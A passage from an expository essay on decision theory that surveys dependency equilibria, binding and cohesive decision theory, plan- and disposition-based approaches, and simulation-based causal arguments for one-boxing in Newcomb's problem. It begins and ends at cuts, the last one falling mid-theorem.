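This record is not enough to give a causal decision maker a reason to cooperate. Suppose Ann and Bob last had contact on Tuesday, Ann decides on Wednesday, and they play on Friday. Her decision cannot influence Bob, so she does better by defecting, however likely he is to cooperate. For her to have a causal reason to cooperate, her decision must be able to influence his. If deciding to cooperate would give him a 90% chance of cooperating, deciding to defect must reduce that chance to 42.5% or less.

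### Strangers who play once

Spohn nevertheless thinks that players should see their decision situations as entangled "even in the absence of communication". In a dialogue with an imaginary critic, he says that this follows from their belief in common rationality. But even if Ann is certain that rational people cooperate, she can only infer what Bob will do if he is rational, not what he will do if she defects. Her defection might be evidence only of her own irrationality, in which case b is close to 1 and defecting is worth almost 5. For cooperation to be in equilibrium, Bob must be at least 50% likely to defect given that she does.

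Strangers may also resemble each other because they had the same upbringing or learned the same theory of rationality. Their acts may then be strongly correlated, but the source of the correlation is causally prior to both decisions, like the gene in Spohn's smoking example. By his own reasoning, strangers in separate cells should therefore defect.

Strangers who can observe each other before they decide are in a better position. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass model "translucent" players, whose change of strategy may be visible to others, for example through facial or bodily clues. In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibria, each player submits a computer program that can base its choice on the other player's program. A player's choice of program can then influence the other's act without any shared history. Spohn and colleagues discuss both as alternatives to their own proposal, which leaves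 open how the players' beliefs become entangled.

Spohn's imaginary critic also asks why entangled players should stay entangled, since a prisoner who notices the connection can reconsider, defect and be better off. Spohn calls this the hardest question. In the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem, he says, a person is committed only to herself, and without an early commitment she would lose the prize. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who breaks the commitment harms the other player but apparently not herself. He suggests that there may be joint commitments that it is individually irrational to break, but he doesn't explain why breaking them would be irrational. He then settles for the weaker claim that one may represent the players as entangled and cooperation as rational for them. He thinks this is enough to stop the argument for defecting in every round of a repeated game.

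### Evidential decision theory under another name?

Players in a dependency equilibrium maximise conditional expected utility, as EDT prescribes. Spohn and colleagues agree that dependency equilibria fit naturally with EDT, as Nash equilibria do with CDT. However, they say they need not choose between EDT and CDT, because entangled beliefs can have a causal explanation. Game theorists usually infer that the players' acts are probabilistically independent because neither causes the other, but this inference is fallacious if the acts have a common cause.

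The reply is right about the fallacy, but causal theorists can accept that the acts are correlated. They deny that Ann should treat the correlation as a reason to act when she cannot influence Bob.

The gap between explaining a correlation and having a reason to act on it also appears in the formal model that Spohn and colleagues use to explain entanglement. Each player has one of several possible mental set-ups, and a fixed "rational law" determines which act follows from each. A joint probability distribution over the players' set-ups is an equilibrium if no player could have had a set-up with a higher conditional expected utility than their own. But players do not choose their set-ups, so this test shows whether Ann can be content with the type of player she is, not what she should do. The same distinction applies to regret about one's type in Newcomb's problem. Spohn and colleagues add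 that players who deviate from the rational law only harm themselves. But if Ann has a cooperative set-up and defects anyway, Bob's set-up stays the same, and she gets 5 instead of 3.

Their other arguments show that dependency equilibria can be supported in the same way as Nash equilibria. If the players share the same conditional beliefs, and each knows that the others have these beliefs and maximise conditional expected utility, the result is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues also adapt the model of deliberation that Joyce took from Skyrms. Players who keep shifting probability towards acts with higher conditional expected utility can settle only at a dependency equilibrium, although they may never settle. Some rules for shifting probability may also gradually remove the correlation between the players' acts, because they adjust each player's probabilities separately. These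 results assume that rational players maximise conditional expected utility, so they cannot persuade a causal theorist who rejects that assumption.

A causal theorist could still use dependency equilibria to describe how people behave. Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami have proposed an equilibrium that matches Spohn's in two-player games, apart from a technical detail, but they regard the reasoning behind it as a mental shortcut. Spohn and colleagues insist that dependency equilibria are an account of rational choice.

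### How many equilibria there are

Under Spohn's definition, every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. We can always approach a Nash equilibrium through distributions in which the players' lapses are independent, and the Nash and dependency conditions then agree in the limit. But there are usually many more dependency equilibria than Nash equilibria.

In a game where Ann has m acts and Bob has n, a joint distribution has mn − 1 free parameters. If every act has positive probability, all of Ann's acts must be equally good for her and all of Bob's for him, which gives (m − 1) + (n − 1) equations. The solutions should therefore form a set with (m − 1)(n − 1) dimensions. This set is a curve if each player has two acts and has 81 dimensions if each has ten. Nash equilibria, by contrast, are usually isolated points.

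Irem Portakal and Bernd Sturmfels made this count precise in 2022 by studying the Spohn variety, the set of all real and complex solutions to these equations. For generic games, meaning all except those with certain special patterns of payoffs, the variety is a single piece of the expected dimension. With two players and two acts each, it is a curve of degree four. *Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) showed that the real solutions of generic games have the same dimension. Real solutions can include negative numbers, which are not probabilities, so this does not guarantee a large set of equilibria in every game. The prisoner's dilemma is a special case in which the curve splits into two pieces, and one contains the symmetric equilibria described above.

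Portakal and Windisch change the definition to include acts of probability zero. They require a player's unused acts to be exactly as good in the limit as the acts the player uses, whereas Spohn requires only that they be no better. They also allow the approximating sequence to contain numbers that are not probabilities. As a result, they count one-sided defection as an equilibrium, although the lone cooperator gets 0 and could have guaranteed herself 1.

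Their definition can also exclude Nash equilibria. In one of their examples, a player has an unused act that always pays the same amount, say 1, and she expects more than that in the Nash equilibrium, say 1.5, so no beliefs about the other player can make the two acts equally good. Portakal and Windisch prove that such exceptions do not arise in generic games. With two players who have two acts each, it is enough that neither player's payoff table has two equal payoffs in the same row or column.

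### Choosing among the equilibria

Some dependency equilibria are bad for everyone. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose "high" or "low". Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Spohn and colleagues show that the players can be in a dependency equilibrium in which they are certain to get nothing. Each believes the other will choose the opposite of whatever she chooses, so neither expects to gain by switching.

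Other equilibria favour one player. With our prisoner's dilemma payoffs, suppose there is a 20% chance that both cooperate, a 40% chance that only Ann cooperates and a 40% chance that both defect. Ann then expects 1 from either act and Bob expects 3, so this is also an equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Spohn and colleagues note that every possible division is a dependency equilibrium. These include the fair divisions that people often propose in experiments, but also very unfair ones.

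One remedy is to consider only equilibria that cannot be improved for one player without making another worse off. This leaves mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and "high" in Hi-Lo. Spohn and colleagues mention this rule but do not adopt it, and they admit that the selection problem looks even more pressing than for Nash equilibria. The rule helps less when the players' interests conflict, as in extortion. If two friends want to go to a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, going together to either concert satisfies the rule. Spohn leaves such cases to bargaining theory.

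Even where the rule leaves only one equilibrium, it is unclear how a player could follow the rule. An equilibrium consists of beliefs as well as acts, and Spohn denies that players choose their beliefs to maximise expected utility. If Ann's evidence suggests that Bob has an 80% chance of cooperating even if she defects, defecting is worth 4.2 to her and cooperating at most 3. There may be another equilibrium in which both cooperate, but that gives her no reason to revise the 80%.

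## Choosing a plan instead of an act

A player can't choose what to believe about another player but can choose a plan, which specifies what to do at each point where a choice will arise. Some philosophers hold that an act is rational if it belongs to the plan the agent would have bound itself to earlier, even if it never did. If they are right, an agent facing the boxes on Friday should do what it would have bound itself to do on Monday, and Tuesday's record might no longer be beyond its influence.

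### Satan's Apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) defends ordinary CDT in a case where it leads to disaster. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within an hour. Eve likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives the pieces utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a utility of −10.

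Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece will not influence her later choices. Taking the first piece gains her 1/2 whatever she does afterwards, because one extra piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0.

If Eve could bind herself at the start, she could take only the first million pieces. Merely resolving to stop would not help, since the next piece would still be worth taking. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. They compare her to an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 cannot influence the others, so he rightly recommends taking piece 37. The other advisors reason the same way, so Eve takes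 every piece and is expelled.

They also reject the suggestion that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, so a norm for whole sequences could not motivate them. They still expect people to bind themselves when they can, but Eve's ability to do so would need to be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out to them that if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each piece, she would be practically certain to lapse infinitely often.

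### The Binding Principle

Meacham turns this defence into a general Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

Meacham's definition of binding starts with a decision problem, which consists of an agent's current credences (degrees of belief), utilities and available acts. A comprehensive strategy assigns to every possible decision problem one of the acts available in it. A decision tree links the problems an agent may face, with an arrow for each act. Meacham forms the tree's binding closure by adding an extra act to every node for each comprehensive strategy. Choosing the extra act leads straight to the outcome that following the strategy from that node would have produced. An agent can bind itself if its tree is the binding closure of some tree.

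Binding in this sense gives the agent more options, not more willpower. Meacham argues that willpower alone would not improve the results of agents who follow standard decision theory. If a plan conforms to the theory, they would have chosen the same acts without it, and they cannot carry out a plan that violates the theory while still following the theory.

The Binding Principle favours EDT in the dispute over "Why ain'cha rich?" Causal theorists point out that evidential agents do badly in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and in the baseball bets. But an evidential agent that could bind itself before seeing the boxes or hearing the predictor's announcements would do so, and would then do well in both cases. The principle therefore excuses its losses. It also excuses a causal agent's losses if the record dates from Thursday, but Meacham considers a predictor who made her prediction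 before the agent was born. No binding can influence that prediction, so a causal agent still takes both boxes and the principle doesn't excuse its losses.

The principle helps CDT in other cases. Reed Richter describes a traveller halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each, who knows that Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable predictor expected him to visit. He has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns round. Following CDT, he spends four hours dithering like this. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight there.

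Meacham nevertheless rejects the principle, because adding binding acts creates a different decision problem. If the traveller had a coin whose tosses Death could not predict, using it to choose a city would raise his chance of survival from almost nothing to 50%. This shows that such coins are useful, but not whether a theory gives good advice to a traveller without one. Meacham accepts only that a theory is not to blame for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. He thinks this does not protect CDT, because other theories can keep Eve in the Garden.

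### Cohesive decision theory

One of these is a theory of his own, cohesive decision theory. The agent should perform the act that belongs to the comprehensive strategy S with the highest cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(S) = Σ_i ic(w_i : S) iu(w_i)

Each w_i is a possible world, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon is a placeholder for one of two operations. In the evidential version, ic(w_i : S) is the initial credence in w_i conditional on the agent's following S. In the causal version, it is the initial credence in w_i "imaged" on S, which means roughly that each world's probability moves to the world that would have been actual had the agent followed S.

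Cohesive decision theory is meant to recommend the acts the agent would have bound itself to if it had been able. The agent doesn't need to have made a plan, or to have unusual willpower or foresight. The agent can also use what it has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different credences. For example, a strategy might be to take an umbrella if the agent comes to expect rain.

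Meacham also gives a version that depends only on the agent's present state of mind:

CoEU₂(S) = Σ_i cr(ic_i) Σ_j ic_i(w_j : S) u(w_j)

Here cr and u are the agent's current credences and utilities, and cr(ic_i) is its current credence that its initial credences were ic_i. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first credences an agent happened to have. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Another option, which Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

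Taking exactly the first 100 pieces of apple would leave Eve with a utility of almost 1. Taking the first 101 would be slightly better, and so on without end, so no strategy is best. In such cases, Meacham lets the agent choose any option close enough to the upper limit. But for every piece, there is a strategy close to the limit that includes taking it. Cohesive decision theory therefore permits Eve to stop without requiring her to. Meacham contrasts his theory with those of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, which can require her to stop if she had planned to.

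### A Newcomb choice followed by a bet

Infinite apples may seem too strange to tell us much about rationality. Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains a finite case, Newcomb Insurance, which Wolfgang Schwarz analyses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. In this case, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was correct. The agent can bet that it was correct, to win $25 or lose $75, or that it was wrong, to win $75 or lose $25.

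| Plan | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet against the predictor | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet against the predictor | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the forecast, an agent that plans to bet on the predictor would get $50 more by doing the opposite at both stages, whether it plans to one-box or two-box. Both plans that include this bet are therefore dominated.

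A causal agent that decides stage by stage will still follow one of them. By the time it bets, it knows which boxes it took. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the bets are worth

U(bet on the predictor) = 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 × 75 = 24

U(bet against the predictor) = 0.01 × 75 − 0.99 × 25 = −24

The agent can foresee at the first stage that it will bet on her. One-boxing is then worth 200p − 75, where p is the agent's probability that she forecast one-boxing, and two-boxing is worth 25. An agent confident that she forecast one-boxing therefore takes one box, and an agent confident that she forecast two-boxing takes both.

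*Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018) traces the trouble to how CDT handles evidence. When a causal agent evaluates an act, it ignores what the act would indicate about things the act does not affect, but after performing the act, it has to use that evidence in its next decision. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong. In his book, he argues that the usual case for two-boxing relies on a principle against choosing an act that you know is worse for you than some identifiable alternative. He thinks that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of acts, which causal agents violate in Newcomb Insurance.

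Schwarz accepts the principle for single acts but not for sequences. At the first stage, the agent controls which boxes it takes but not how it will bet, so it should treat its later act like another person's. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both be better off if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, an agent that one-boxes and bets on the predictor could not have got the extra $50 by changing its choice at either stage. If it had taken both boxes, it would still have bet on her and received $25.

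### Evaluating whole plans causally

A causal theorist who finds this unsatisfying can evaluate plans instead of single acts. Rothfus (2022) proposes such a theory in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, responding to Jack Spencer's Guaranteed Principle. Roughly, the principle requires a rational agent to prefer a decision where it can guarantee itself a given amount over one where it must accept less.

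A causal agent can violate this principle because it usually values its present and future acts differently. Suppose you can take one of two closed boxes or an envelope containing $40. A predictor has put $100 in whichever box she expected you not to take. While you are undecided, each box looks worth $50, so you will take a box and probably find it empty. If you foresee this, you will accept $35 to avoid the decision, even though the envelope would have guaranteed you $40. If you instead value taking a box tomorrow as you would value taking it now, you will value it at $50 and turn down the $35. Rothfus's theory treats present and future acts alike and so satisfies the principle in Spencer's problem, but he shows that treating them alike does not always satisfy it.

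In Newcomb Insurance, a causal evaluation of whole plans gives:

U(one-box, bet on the predictor) = 200p − 75

U(one-box, bet against the predictor) = 75

U(two-box, bet on the predictor) = 25

U(two-box, bet against the predictor) = 200p − 25

For every value of p, one of the plans to bet against the predictor is best, so an agent that chooses the best plan avoids the dominated ones. However, the agent will struggle to settle on a plan. Once it decides to one-box, it becomes confident that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and two-boxing looks better. The reverse happens if it decides to two-box. In a later post, Schwarz observes that a plan can maximise causal expected utility in such cases only if you believe you will not choose it.

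The deliberation Joyce describes would settle at p = 1/2, where both plans to bet against the predictor are worth $75. Schwarz agrees for the case where the predictor can foresee that you will be undecided but not how you will break the tie. If she can also foresee how you will break the tie, you will almost certainly lose a bet against her. Being undecided is then worth only about $25, because you will probably end up with either $75 or −$25. By Schwarz's method, the only equilibrium is now indecision between the two plans to bet on her, so choosing among plans leads back to the dominated ones. This is the same dispute, in a new setting, that Arntzenius and Plommer have about mixed decisions.

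Avoiding dominated plans can also be expensive. With a 99% accurate predictor, agents who one-box and bet that the predictor was right gain $123 on average. Agents who two-box and bet that the predictor was wrong lose $23 on average, even though their plan dominates the first.

EDT also has trouble with sequences of choices. In *Dynamic consistency in the logic of decision* (2020), Rothfus showed that EDT evaluates plans consistently over time in a restricted class of problems but can fail to outside it. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) extends a similar charge to any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates, given the assumptions about belief that support the charges against CDT and EDT. Newcomb Insurance is therefore a weak reason for preferring EDT.

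### Why planning does not lead to one-boxing

In these calculations, the probability p is the same for all four plans because none of them influences the forecast. The same rule favours two-boxing in Newcomb's original problem. On Wednesday, with the record already made on Tuesday, planning to one-box looks $1,000 worse than planning to two-box, just as binding did. Adding more acts to the plan makes no difference unless one of them affects the record.

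Using the agent's initial credences instead of its current ones, as Meacham proposes, does not help either. Without evidence about the predictor, the agent may assign a different probability to a one-boxing forecast, but the $1,000 difference remains because Friday's act still has no influence on the forecast.

An earlier standpoint matters only if adopting the plan then would have had effects. If the agent imagines committing itself on Monday, Tuesday's record has not yet been made, so the causal calculation favours one-boxing. As *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* notes, the policy CDT recommends in advance therefore depends on the date from which the agent looks ahead. A plan adopted at any time after birth cannot affect a prediction based on the agent's DNA at birth.

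It is unclear whether the causal version of Meacham's formula allows for this influence. In the formula, we suppose that the agent acts in accordance with S. If the agent faces no choice before Friday, a one-boxing strategy and a two-boxing strategy may differ only in Friday's act. Tuesday's record is then the same under both, and the formula favours two-boxing. The result changes only if acting in accordance with S includes having had, since before Tuesday, the state of mind that will lead to one-boxing. Meacham's talk of what the agent would have bound itself to suggests this reading, but his formula does not require it.

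The evidential version recommends one-boxing on either reading, even in the transparent game, where Meacham admits that the advice is counterintuitive. In the causal version, the agent can affect Tuesday's record only if the theorist imagines an earlier commitment.

### Dispositions instead of plans

Gauthier evaluates dispositions instead of plans. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he counts a disposition as rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. Acts that express a rational disposition are then rational too, even if another act would benefit the person more on that occasion.

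His main example is constrained maximisation. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the best expected results. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit her more, and defects against everyone else.

With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other with probability a, and both defect if they do not. Each has a probability e of mistaking a straightforward maximiser for one of her own kind, in which case she cooperates and he defects. The expected payoffs are:

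Constrained maximiser: 0.5(1 + 2a) + 0.5(1 − e) = 1 + a − 0.5e

Straightforward maximiser: 0.5(1 + 4e) + 0.5 = 1 + 2e

The constrained disposition does better if a is more than 2.5 times e. For example, if constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time, they do better as long as they misjudge less than 36% of the straightforward ones.

This advantage arises because other people can detect the disposition before they act, as Newcomb's predictor does. When an agent is choosing which disposition to acquire on Wednesday, only records made later count in favour of a one-boxing disposition. A Tuesday record also counts if we ask instead which disposition it would have been best to have all along. But that question is about what sort of agent it is good to have been, which a causal theorist regards as separate from what to do on Friday.

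Justin Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, argues that Gauthier's formulation has serious problems and develops one that he considers more defensible. He compares his theory with CDT by asking which better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality, and concludes that his does. He does not think that intuitions about cases give a strong reason to prefer either theory. Like Gauthier, he evaluates dispositions, so the same choice of date arises for his theory.

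Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge makes it harder to argue that a disposition is rational because it makes people rich. The demon in this case effectively gives a million to anyone it believes is disposed to two-box. Schwarz regards this as completely analogous to the original problem, in which the demon favours one-boxers. Which disposition pays better thus depends on which demons one is likely to meet.

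### Honouring a plan one never adopted

Suppose an agent first hears of the boxes on Friday, after the predictor has made its prediction from a record dated Tuesday. The agent never planned to one-box, and no earlier self is relying on it to do so. It is hard to see why the agent should give up $1,000 to carry out a plan that only a philosopher has attributed to it.

Critics similarly ask Meacham why people should choose by their initial credences instead of their current ones. He replies that the objection is circular if it assumes that reasonable choices maximise expected utility by current credences, since cohesive decision theory rejects that standard. In his view, a decision theory is justified by giving intuitively correct advice, and avoiding Eve's disaster counts in favour of cohesive decision theory. His defenders can add that a theory of rationality can apply to people who haven't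 adopted it. Causal theorists, for example, think Eve should maximise expected utility even though she never resolved to do so.

This is the best reply, but it makes the case for cohesive decision theory depend on the theory's advice in other cases. Meacham himself mentions an alcoholic who likes her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink once she is there.

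Defenders of plans also face the question of why an agent should coordinate with its past and future selves if it need not coordinate with other people. Easwaran and Stern discuss the corresponding question about credences in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. They hold that rationality requires a person's credences to cohere over time only in particular cases. A defender of plans could make a similarly limited claim about choices.

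Meacham also sketches a theory that covers different agents. Each agent finds the combination of strategies for all possible agents that is best by its own utilities, and then does its own part. Eve's advisors all want what is best for her, so they could use this method to keep her in the Garden if they settled on the same combination. The method would not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. By Ann's utilities, the best combination has her defecting while Bob cooperates, and by Bob's, it has him defecting while Ann cooperates, so both would defect.

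An agent usually has the same aims on Monday and Friday, so the agent's Monday and Friday selves are more like the advisors than like Ann and Bob. When the advisors refuse enough pieces, their refusals together keep Eve in the Garden. But leaving the $1,000 behind on Friday does not help fill the opaque box, alone or in combination with the agent's other acts. A causal theorist can therefore accept a plan-based solution to Satan's Apple and still take both boxes when the record dates from Tuesday.

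## Causal choice when you may be the predictor's simulation

If the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the agent in detail, the agent may be the simulation. The simulated agent seems to be facing the boxes on Friday, but the simulation runs earlier, and the predictor fills the real opaque box according to what the simulated agent does. Leaving the $1,000 behind in the simulation would therefore help cause her to fill the box, so an agent that can't tell whether it is real or simulated has a causal reason to one-box. This uncertainty is self-locating, meaning it concerns who or where the agent is.

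### The argument from simulation

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reaches this conclusion by asking how anyone could predict such choices almost perfectly. When someone finds Newcomb's problem hard, any of their memories might affect their decision. Neal therefore thinks the only plausible method is to measure the relevant details of the person's brain and simulate their thinking on a very powerful computer. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, as functionalists hold, the simulation is conscious too, and you cannot know that you are not the simulation.

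Neal had written a paper on this idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came up with it independently and published it on his blog in 2005. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that can predict your future behaviour. He calls predicting your choice "you-complete", meaning it is as hard as predicting anything else about you. For example, you could take one box if some words that happen to cross your mind have an odd number of letters. A predictor would have to predict those stray thoughts to predict your choice.

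Let q be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real box, and if it is not, one-boxing costs $1,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

1,000,000q − 1,000(1 − q)

With q at 1/2, this comes to $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever q is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%.

In a comment on Aaronson's post, the economist Robin Hanson called the problem an ordinary case of time-inconsistency, since the best choice changes once the predictor has her last data. Aaronson agreed, but replied that the problem is strange because it equates the moment just before she gets the data with the moment of choice. If he is right, the causal reason for binding before the record is made also applies on what seems to be Friday. Neal thinks the argument also answers the objection that a friend who can see into the opaque box would always advise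 taking both. If you are simulated, the friend may not exist, and a real friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box.

The figure of $499,500 depends on the simulated agent wanting the real one to have the money. Neal supposes that it sympathises with the real agent, or had always meant to give the money to charity. Aaronson stipulates that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. Without some such assumption, the argument fails, because an agent that cares only about its own future gains nothing by one-boxing if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real.

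In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer distinguish this argument from theories like Spohn's, in which one decision causes both the prediction and the act. In this argument, an agent who may be the simulation influences either the prediction or the real act, but not both.

### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

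Neal's argument is most convincing for a nearly perfect predictor. Cooper and colleagues extend it to a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Ex ante, one-boxing against this predictor is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

To explain this accuracy by simulation, they suppose that the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxes. If it lands heads, she runs no simulation and fills the box with probability 1/2. One-boxers then find a full box 75% of the time, and two-boxers 25% of the time.

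The question of how confident the agent should be that it is the simulation resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, a researcher wakes Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Between the two awakenings, the researcher gives her a drug that makes her forget the first. Halfers hold that when Beauty wakes, she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she was certain to wake either way. Thirders hold that the probability should be 1/3, because in a long series of these experiments, a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

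In the predictor's version, a halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and divides it equally between the real agent and the simulation, so q is 1/4. A thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three possibilities: being real after heads, being real after tails and being simulated after tails. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then:

Halfing: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = 249,250

Thirding: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ 332,667

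Both methods favour one-boxing, but only the thirder's figure is proportional to the ex ante difference. To see this, write M for the prize in the opaque box and k for the sum in the transparent one:

Ex ante: M/2 − k

Thirding: M/3 − 2k/3 = 2/3 × (M/2 − k)

Halfing: M/4 − 3k/4

If k is $1,000, one-boxing is the ex ante optimal policy whenever M is above $2,000, and a thirder will always follow it. A halfer one-boxes only if M is above $3,000. If M is $2,500, the halfer takes both boxes and is $250 worse off on average.

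Thirding matches the ex ante comparison because it weights each position by how often it is expected to occur. There is always one real agent and, on average, half a simulated one, for a total of 1.5. Multiplying the thirder's advantage by 1.5 gives the ex ante difference of $499,000.

The halfer's choice can also depend on how the predictor makes mistakes. Neal points out that a predictor who is often wrong may still run accurate simulations, if a careless assistant introduces the errors afterwards. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent once, and the assistant reverses the result a quarter of the time. Halfers and thirders then agree that q is 1/2. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 25% to 75%. With a prize of $2,500, one-boxing has a causal advantage of 1/2 × 1,250 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $125. The halfer therefore now one-boxes, although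 the predictor is as accurate as before.

A causal theorist needs a better reason to adopt thirding than its higher payoff. Neal argues that people should condition on everything they remember, but not on which person with those memories they are. If each awakening has the same tiny chance of producing Beauty's exact present experience, two awakenings make it about twice as likely that somebody has that experience. This favours tails by two to one, as thirders claim. But the argument applies to Newcomb's problem only if the real and simulated agents' memories differ in some detail. If the simulation duplicates every memory, running it does not make it more likely that somebody has those memories, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

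### Dependants and dependence functions

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that thirding supports the ex ante optimal policy in problems where exact copies of the agent make all the related choices. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the result extends to predictors and twins who resemble the agent less closely.

They use the term "dependant" for any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, even if the policy is only evidence about that behaviour. A policy π assigns a probability to each available act. For each dependant j, a dependence function F_j gives the policy that j follows if the agent follows π. If p is the probability that the agent one-boxes, the 75% accurate predictor fills the box with probability

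F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

The real agent also counts as a dependant, and normally follows π. A decision problem passes through a series of states, and in each state one dependant acts. The act leads to another state, perhaps with an element of chance, until the problem ends and the agent receives its payoff.

The agent evaluates an act by considering what would happen if it performed that act in its present state and the policy π governed every other choice. π is compatible with CDT if every act it might select is best by this test when the agent expects to follow π. This is the ratifiability condition, applied to policies that may randomise.

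Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora faces the choice twice, because a drug makes her forget the first occasion, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only Dorothea does. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

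F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Simulations could produce exactly this pattern. Each time Theodora has to choose, she could simulate Dorothea three times, then with probability 5/6 do what most of the simulations do, and otherwise do the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder in Dorothea's position is 1/7 confident that she is real.

An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence function can be written as a polynomial in the act probabilities with no negative coefficients. Simulations can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, and the optimal policies of the approximate problems converge on those of the original. If the function is differentiable, the theorist can also use a different simulation model for each policy that only has to match the effects of small changes to that policy. The agent's policy is then evidence about which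 simulations are running, but does not cause them to run.

### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Cooper and colleagues then do without simulations altogether. Their theory of self-locating belief, Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), gives each dependant a weight ρ_j and a transformation function τ_j. The function τ_j(a, π) specifies what the dependant does if the agent chooses act a in the dependant's place. For every alternative policy π′, the weight and the function must satisfy

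F_j(π + ε(π′ − π)) = F_j(π) + ε ρ_j [Σ_a π′(a) τ_j(a, π) − F_j(π)] + o(ε)

where o(ε) is an error that becomes negligible relative to ε as ε shrinks. In other words, if the agent's policy shifts slightly towards a, the dependant's policy shifts towards τ_j(a, π) at ρ_j times the rate. If i(s) is the dependant that acts in state s, the agent's credence that it is in s is

P(s | π) = ρ_i(s) E[#(s) | π] / Σ_s′ ρ_i(s′) E[#(s′) | π]

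Here E[#(s) | π] is the expected number of times s occurs. If every dependant is an exact copy of the agent, all the weights can be 1, and the formula gives ordinary thirding.

For the 75% accurate predictor, we can give both the real agent and the prediction a weight of 1. The agent is then 1/2 confident that it is the prediction. If it is, one-boxing fills the box with probability 0.75 and two-boxing fills it with probability 0.25. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

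1/2 × 500,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = 249,500

The calculation is the same as with the careless assistant, but it no longer assumes that anyone ran a simulation.

GGT also covers cases that have no exact simulation model. In another version of the twins' dilemma, Dorothea takes a drug that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random, and F(p) for Theodora is √(0.8p + 0.1). With one suitable choice of weights, Dorothea assigns probability 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora on one of Theodora's two awakenings. If she is herself, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is Theodora, cooperating makes Theodora 0.2 more likely to cooperate both times, which raises Dorothea's expected payoff by 0.6. The net advantage of cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she should cooperate, which is also the ex ante optimal policy.

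The main theorem covers all problems with differentiable dependence functions. A policy π is compatible with CDT under GGT if and only if, for every act a,

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0

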